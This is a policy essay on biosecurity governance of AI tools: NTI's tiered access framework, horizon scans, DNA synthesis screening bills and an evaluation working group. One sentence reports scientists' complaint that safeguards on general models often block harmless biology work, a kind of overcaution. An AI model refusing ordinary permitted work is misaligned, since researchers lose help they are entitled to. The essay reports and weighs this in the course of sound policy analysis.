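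The host checks an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group to establish that someone is an identifiable, legitimate user. If the user also needs a reason for access, the host confirms their identity more firmly with a call or an official document. It also looks for signs that the user belongs to the scientific community, such as publications, and for completed training on misuse, if a course exists. If access is for a specific project, the host looks at grant documents or evidence of institutional oversight, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

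The gene therapy model at level 3, for example, designs variants of the viruses that carry genes into a patient's cells, so that the patient's existing immunity will not stop them. A doctoral student trying it through an API needs only a working email address and a confirmed affiliation. To get the weights and fine-tune the model herself, she must also prove her identity, show that she is part of the scientific community and give a reason. The licence should forbid her to pass the model on. Oddly, Carter and Butchello suggest many ways to check who she is but hardly any to check her reason. Close scrutiny of the work itself begins only with the project documents at level 4.

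### Rating the tools

The choice of safeguards depends on the level a tool receives. Carter and Butchello ask developers to compare their tool with a list of misuse scenarios for eight types of tool, adapted from an index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe. Three further factors can raise a tool's level. One is training on new experimental data, especially about pathogens, because others may be unable to match the result. The other two are the ability to produce working designs very different from anything in nature and the ability to generalise across many organisms.

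Two of their examples show how much judgement this takes. The general model in the table works across many domains of life, which counts as a risk factor, yet it is rated one level lower than the gene therapy model, which is unlikely to work for any other virus. Carter and Butchello presumably rate the general model lower because nobody has validated its designs in a laboratory. But anyone who downloads its weights can fine-tune them, as somebody did with Evo. A developer who rates a general model by what it does at release may underestimate what others can turn it into.

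Most developers would also rate their own work with little help. In many of the case studies, the organisations had judged the risks ad hoc. Few academic laboratories know enough about how people develop biological weapons, and who might try, to assess the risks properly. The decision was straightforward for one American national laboratory because its government sponsor had told it to restrict its epidemic model. Other developers have an incentive to choose a low level, because a high one brings more work and fewer users. Carter and Butchello present their guidance as a starting point and want funders to pay for public rubrics vetted by biosecurity experts. Without those, two laboratories acting in good faith could give the same tool different levels.

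### Openness, fairness and cost

Many academic protein designers support open code on principle. When *Nature* published Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without requiring the company to release the code, scientists criticised both the journal and the company. Google DeepMind had offered non-commercial researchers a free web server, but after the backlash it promised to release the weights and the code for running the model. Academics can now download the weights, and anyone can use the server. Carter and Butchello favour tiered access of this kind, although AlphaFold 3's tiers are based on whether users are academic or commercial rather than on how dangerous their uses are.

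Openness also lets other scientists check a result and build on it, and many journals and funders require it. The laboratory that restricted its epidemic model found few journals willing to publish the results. Carter and Butchello therefore recommend that hosts, whenever possible, accept peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access, even to the full model.

They also point out that an open model is useless to a biologist who can't program or has no powerful computer, so an API can bring in more people than a free download would. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein design researchers, reports that sharing code, weights and data sped up the development of new methods and brought in researchers from more disciplines, and that hosting the tools on web servers then reached more users. Managed access would therefore be a small burden for most users but a larger one for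 other developers, who need direct access to the model's internals.

Fairness is harder to secure because checks on affiliation and publications favour people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, not software, to decide. But NTI heard little from the scientists most likely to be shut out. The report names 30 participants, and none is listed under an institution based in Africa, Asia or Latin America. NTI could easily have found scientists there to consult, since the Forum has members in all three regions.

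Managing access also takes money for computers to run the model and staff to vet its users. Academic laboratories can rarely afford either once a project ends, which is one reason they release tools openly. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to give cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for standard licences and shared platforms. They want developers to consider misuse before training a model and to record what they learn from restricting access. They also want platforms to apply transparent criteria and keep tools easy to find, compare and maintain.

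A shared platform would save each laboratory from having to vet users itself. American national laboratories have the computers and lawyers to run one, but foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the United States government. One interviewee added that some scientists may not want to identify themselves at all, because they fear their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

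### Can restrictions hold if others rebuild the model?

Restricting one model achieves little if other people can build their own version, as the developers of OpenFold did with AlphaFold 2. Yassif, writing for NTI in February 2026, argued for managing access to training data as well. Most of the data that future biological models will need does not exist yet, so funders and laboratories could restrict large new datasets without restricting data that is already public. They could not effectively withdraw the public data, and public health agencies rely on it. She left open whether the restrictions should cover only data on human pathogens or a wider range.

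This is the best available answer to replication, but it works only for models that need the new data, and only if the laboratories generating the data cooperate, wherever they are. For models that people can train on public data, managed access will probably delay misuse but not prevent it. A delay still has some value if DNA manufacturers use the time to improve their screening.

### Who should vouch for the user?

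In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose leaving much of the checking to research institutions. Two of the three also wrote *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, and the proposal follows from that paper's objection to screening: if nobody can reliably tell whether a design is dangerous, it makes more sense to check the designer. They model the proposal on anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks verify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions.

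Researchers would apply for access through an institution, which would verify their identity and vouch for the purpose of their work. The host would decide which institutions to trust, with stricter requirements for riskier models. It would also screen outputs and watch for behaviour that did not fit the stated purpose. For example, a reviewer would let an influenza vaccine researcher continue after generating something resembling a viral protein, but would look more closely if the same output came from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria.

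This arrangement has two advantages over Carter and Butchello's. Small laboratories would have less vetting to do, and a host could cut off institutions that repeatedly vouched for the wrong people. Feldman and colleagues also suggest that American funding agencies could make such controls a condition of their grants, probably without new legislation. Carter and Butchello would wait until managed access is more common before having governments offer incentives.

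Feldman and colleagues' system would be harsher on outsiders, however. An independent researcher would need an institution to sponsor them, whereas Carter and Butchello would accept membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. Hosts would share lists of people they had excluded, and each host would handle its own appeals, so a scientist excluded from one platform by mistake could be excluded from others too. The system would also use US government lists to bar people, which would be awkward because it is meant to serve scientists everywhere. Feldman and colleagues concede that their system can't control open-source models. They would have developers stop releasing biological AI tools openly, while Carter and Butchello would leave level 1 tools open to everyone.

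### Who manages access already

Several developers restricted access before the framework appeared. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and gives academics open access to a smaller version. Microsoft and IBBIS announced tiered access to the riskier data and tools from the study by Wittmann and colleagues. CEPI has committed to a platform that would give vaccine researchers broad but managed access to its biological AI tools. Google DeepMind (2024) said it was sharing its protein design system AlphaProteo in phases and contributing to the Forum's work on good practice. Yassif and colleagues also point to the access programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for their life science products.

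These examples show that tiered access can work, at least for organisations with money and staff. They are weaker evidence that academic laboratories will adopt it for biosecurity, since companies often restrict their tools partly to protect their business. Academics have shown some willingness. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, more than 170 scientists who lead research teams signed commitments on responsible development in 2024. That November, however, Carter and colleagues noted that the signatories had yet to work out how to put the commitments into practice.

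In February 2026, Yassif announced that NTI's next steps are to define the risk tiers more clearly and to work with partners on a platform that demonstrates managed access. The platform matters more for academic developers, who may have nowhere affordable to host a tool even if they accept a high rating for it.

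## The horizon scans and the working group on evaluations

A developer who rates a tool's risk needs to know what AI can already do in biology and what it may soon do. NTI plans to publish a horizon scan of these capabilities every six months for policymakers, biosecurity experts and developers. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* page, advances often appear in model releases and product launches before any peer-reviewed paper describes them.

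Nikki Teran wrote both scans published so far. The first, for Winter 2025-2026, came out in March 2026 and drew on published work and on exchanges in late 2025 with 21 experts from universities, industry and policy. The Forum's working group on horizon scanning comments on the drafts. NTI invites some new experts each time and asks earlier ones back, which makes it easier to see how opinion has changed. The Spring 2026 scan covers events up to 1 April, with an addition on models released later that month. A third scan was due in the autumn under the six-month schedule, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

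### What the experts expected

Teran forecast that AI agents would get much better at using biological software over the next 6 to 18 months, especially for analysing data. She expected less progress in agents that design new proteins or organisms. She also expected commercial tools to let users type requests in ordinary language. New protein and genome models would produce more designs that work, she predicted, so scientists would need fewer rounds of testing.

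She also expected more automated laboratories, including some moving towards operating without people. In those laboratories, AI could run a closed loop, in which it designs something, has robots make and test it, and uses the results to improve the next design. This worried her because oversight now depends partly on trained scientists noticing dangerous work. Laboratories without people need checks built into the system.

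According to the first scan, LLMs would run biological workflows at least as well as human experts within two to five years. Researchers might describe the function they want and leave an AI system to design and produce the protein or organism. The second scan highlighted models that continuously retrain on the results of their own experiments. Teran thought such cycles could produce rapid gains that would be hard to predict or reverse, and might remove the need for hands-on expertise, which now stops many people from turning a design into something physical.

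Both scans describe obstacles to this. Biological data are often scarce and messy. Laboratories measure the same thing in different ways and leave out details of their methods, so a model may learn the quirks of an experiment instead of the biology. Models also still perform poorly on cases very different from their training data. A laboratory loop could help by collecting the missing data, but if the desired function is too far from anything known, there may be no series of small improvements that leads to it.

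Some of the experts thought scientists already had enough data and only needed a cleverer model to connect it, while others thought the data was too messy and incomplete for AI to make major advances. Restricting new datasets, as Yassif proposed, could hold back dangerous capabilities if the second group is right, but would achieve much less if the first group is. The experts were also divided on whether AI companies would keep up their voluntary safeguards as competition grew.

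Teran gave no probabilities and few measurable criteria, and she usually wrote that "some" experts held a view without saying how many. The scans are therefore useful for learning what specialists worry about, but hard to score as forecasts.

### How the forecasts have done

The forecast about agents has held up well. On 16 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery, with a plugin that connects OpenAI's coding agent to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. It beat OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in a biology benchmark. A later version added the stronger coding and tool use of GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026). Some experts had told Teran for the Spring scan that companies seemed to have paused in connecting LLMs to biological tools, but that impression was out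 of date within weeks.

The forecast about laboratories has been less accurate so far. Despite GPT-5's experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks, Teran reported by the spring that automation had not brought the changes some people had anticipated. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, wrote in Fortune in October that AI had still not removed the need for DNA, equipment and a working laboratory (Panjabi 2026, *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*). The forecast period runs until about the middle of 2027, so it is too early to say the forecast was wrong.

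Teran's warning that AI would outpace existing safeguards looks sound for synthesis screening. In November, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents had made many screening protocols potentially inadequate without further repairs. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds such repairs, but they also said they would prioritize screening less if it stopped being effective.

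### The American screening bill

The Spring scan called the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S.3741) the most significant policy development of the period. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026. (Teran gave the date as 4 February, which was when Cotton announced it, as National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) makes clear.)

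The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines for making it, to people in the United States. Sellers would have to check orders against an official list of dangerous sequences and verify that their customers were legitimate. The government would audit sellers and test them at random with simulated attempts to get past the checks. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000.

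Teran reported that analysts criticized the bill for relying on similarity to known sequences. The criticism is fair about the main requirement, since a list can only contain sequences someone has thought to add. But the bill also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop prototype models that predict function from sequence, and to work out how to judge whether a new sequence is dangerous. It would also require a review of the rules at least every two years. It can't make function-based screening reliable by the time the first rules take effect.

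Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting it, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum toward mandatory screening to this industry support and to shared national security concerns, but lists gridlock in Congress among the obstacles. She also expects American rules to spread screening abroad, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers.

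The legislation has stalled so far. Panjabi noted in October that the Senate bill had not moved since January. A companion bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 10197, was introduced only on 31 August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The House passed a narrower bill in July, but the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation", through voluntary standards.

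The first binding requirement came from the White House instead. On 5 November 2026 it issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life science research to buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomed the verification and penalties but pointed out that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone, and that a later administration could change the policy. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s coverage, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the policy real progress but doubted that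 NIST would get enough money for the work.

Teran was right to leave open whether S.3741 would advance. But the Spring scan didn't mention the coming White House policy, even though the deadline an executive order had set for it passed in August 2025. NTI now wants sponsors to merge the two main bills and Congress to pass the result early in its next term. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their legislation.

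### Restricted release of life science models

Companies have moved faster than Congress, at least with their own products. OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind as a preview to approved organisations. Early partners included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. OpenAI had opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide by June and ended it on 11 September, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). An ordinary subscription still does not include access. Organisations must apply, and applicants for the preview had to provide evidence of legitimate research on OpenAI's *Request access* form.

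OpenAI kept the vetting while letting in many more users, which is what Carter and Butchello's framework would recommend for a risky tool behind an API. This also shows that a company can manage access to a product and make money from it. Outsiders can't tell how strict the vetting is, though, because OpenAI decides whom to admit. Scientists told Teran that the safeguards on general models often blocked harmless work, so a special programme for biologists may be partly a remedy for that.

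Restrictions can also fail or be short-lived. In April, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability and gave it only to vetted partners. Teran cited reports of unauthorised access within days. In June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards.

Secrecy also makes the field harder to follow. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company, attributes much of the improvement in its latest system to private data and methods, and gives outsiders no access to the system. This may prevent some misuse, but it also makes it hard for Teran's experts or a government to find out what the system can do. Such secrets may not last long, however. Boltz-1, an open competitor with abilities comparable to AlphaFold 3's, appeared six months after AlphaFold 3 and needed a quarter of the computing power to train.

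### The working group on evaluations

Companies increasingly rely on tests of what their models can do when deciding who gets access and which safeguards to add. In the summer of 2026, NTI | bio and China's Concordia AI launched a working group through the Forum to make those tests easier to compare and interpret, with technical input from SecureBio. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* sets out four lines of work, covering both general-purpose models and biological AI tools.

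The group starts with the question of whether evaluation scores can be compared. A score depends on the whole system under test, including the model, its instructions, its settings and any attached tools or safeguards. It also depends on which tasks the evaluators choose, how hard they try to get the system's best performance, how they mark the answers and what they compare them with.

NTI's example is reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. Suppose two evaluators run the same model on the same test, and one reports 62% at "max" while the other reports 54% at "high". (The figures are invented.) If neither reports the setting, a reader may conclude that the company has weakened the model or that one of the evaluators made a mistake. If the company has promised to add safeguards once the model scores 60%, whether it has to add them depends on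 which setting is used.

Reporting the setting would explain the gap, but someone would still have to decide which score to use. "Max" is better for estimating what a determined user could get from the model, while a lower setting might better describe everyday use. Full reporting also cannot establish that two different tests measure the same ability. The group plans to work out which conditions evaluators must keep the same and which differences they only need to report. Where the published evidence does not allow a comparison, the group intends to say so and identify the study that would make one possible.

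For the second line of work, relevance to risk, the group will match tests to published threat models. A threat model specifies who might attempt harm, in what setting and by what route. A better score matters if the ability it measures removes an obstacle on that route or makes the resulting harm worse. Knowing more facts may be of little use to someone who lacks materials or laboratory skill, but help working out why an experiment failed might get them past a step that would otherwise have stopped them. The group will treat help for beginners separately from help that extends what an expert can do, much as the 2025 statement separated lower barriers from a higher ceiling.

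The third line concerns the quality of the tests. A valid test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and a reliable one gives similar scores when evaluators repeat it or different people mark it. A model may also have seen the questions in training, or all the leading models may score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them. In an example from the first horizon scan, leading LLMs had outperformed human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of expert knowledge, yet the Active Site trial found no clear benefit to beginners in the laboratory. The group wants to learn how results from written tests relate to results from laboratory trials.

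The last line is the use of results in decisions, which requires knowing what each kind of study can establish.

| Study | What it tests | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | How a model or system performs on set tasks | An estimate of its ability, and comparison with other models tested in the same way | Whether a low scorer really lacks the ability, unless the test was sensitive and the evaluators got the best out of the system |
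| Safeguard evaluation | Whether particular controls prevent harmful help | How well those controls work in the tested set-up | Whether the model underneath has the dangerous ability |
| Uplift study | How people perform with and without AI | The effect of AI on those people and tasks | The effect on other people, or with other tools and resources |

A model that refuses every dangerous request would do very well in a safeguard evaluation, but its weights could still be unsafe to publish. An uplift study, like the Active Site trial, may be too small to detect a real effect. Teran considered uplift studies much more informative about real risk than ordinary benchmarks. The working group does not accept that ranking in general, since a study of students provides little evidence about trained virologists.

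None of the three directly measures biological risk, which also depends on how many people want to cause harm, what they can already do, whether they can obtain materials and how good the defences are. A large improvement in a model's score may leave the risk unchanged if another step still stops everyone, and a small improvement at that step could matter a great deal.

### Working with Chinese evaluators

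The participants come from organisations that develop or run such evaluations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Forum's members come from a wider range of places, but much of the testing takes place in these four. NTI says that many of the evaluators have had little technical contact with one another.

Official cooperation on biosecurity is difficult, so much of the dialogue between China and the United States has taken place in unofficial talks between experts. After the two presidents met in May 2026, Teran (2026) took remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a sign that official talks might follow. NTI has issued a joint statement on biosecurity and AI with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. NTI reported that 85% of registered American voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks in a poll it commissioned with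 ReThink Media, though those voters may not support sharing technical details.

Participants in the working group may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and must keep to general points about method. They may not exchange exact prompts, ways around safeguards, unpublished test questions or biological protocols. Experts had told Teran in late 2025 that export controls might come to cover model evaluations, and the group's rules probably reflect that worry as well as the danger of misuse. The rules make it much easier for a Chinese and an American evaluator to sit in the same meeting. But the settings and test questions that would explain a puzzling result are often unpublished, and then the group can only point out what is missing. NTI's separate OpenAI-funded project may show how much more organisations could lawfully share.

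NTI does not publish the list of participants. Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. An evaluator can therefore admit that a method is weak without embarrassing their employer, which helps a group meant to improve methods. Without the list, however, outsiders can't check whether AI companies dominate the group that is drafting the reporting rules for tests of their own models. NTI could address part of this problem by naming the participating organisations while keeping individuals' remarks confidential.

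The group has no power to certify models, audit companies or decide on releases, and its guidance will be voluntary. This might make evaluators more willing to take part, but a company that dislikes the reporting template can ignore it.

### Who decides what score is too high?

Several experts told Teran for the Spring scan that the field had produced many measurements without first agreeing how much risk was tolerable. Without agreed limits, or "red lines", a government that receives a worrying result has no set way to turn it into policy. The experts wanted to move beyond evaluations as the main tool of governance, but a few months later NTI started a working group on evaluations.

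Panjabi makes a similar complaint about the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in October 2026. The accord leaves companies largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. He wants triggers for action agreed in advance, as they were when two members of a family in Cambodia caught H5N1 influenza in 2023. His team had already decided that sustained spread between people would indicate an emergency. They found no sign of it, so he advised against alerting the president.

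For AI, he proposes watching for three events: someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that once required expert judgement; someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory; or AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. He pairs them with independent testing of models before release, tools for tracing designs, and wider screening by DNA suppliers and laboratories.

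These measures are sensible but odd as responses, because governments would have to put them in place before the events happened. Independent testing is how anyone would discover the first event, and recognising the second would require tracing tools. Panjabi's triggers also need definitions, since two evaluators could look at the same uplift study and disagree about whether AI had "substantially" reduced the need for experience.

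The working group could help here. Governments can set a limit based on human performance, such as how many beginners complete a task, without waiting for better tests. A limit based on a benchmark score is of little use until evaluators report their settings and know what the test measures. The group will examine how thresholds affect the use of results but does not plan to set any.

The working group's most promising idea is an exercise in which participants say what they would do about safeguards, deployment and release in response to the same real or hypothetical finding. If they disagree, the organisers will try to find out whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different threats or had different limits. The group also plans a research agenda, a classification of evaluations and a reporting template. In late October 2026, NTI's launch notice still described the group's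 publications as future work.
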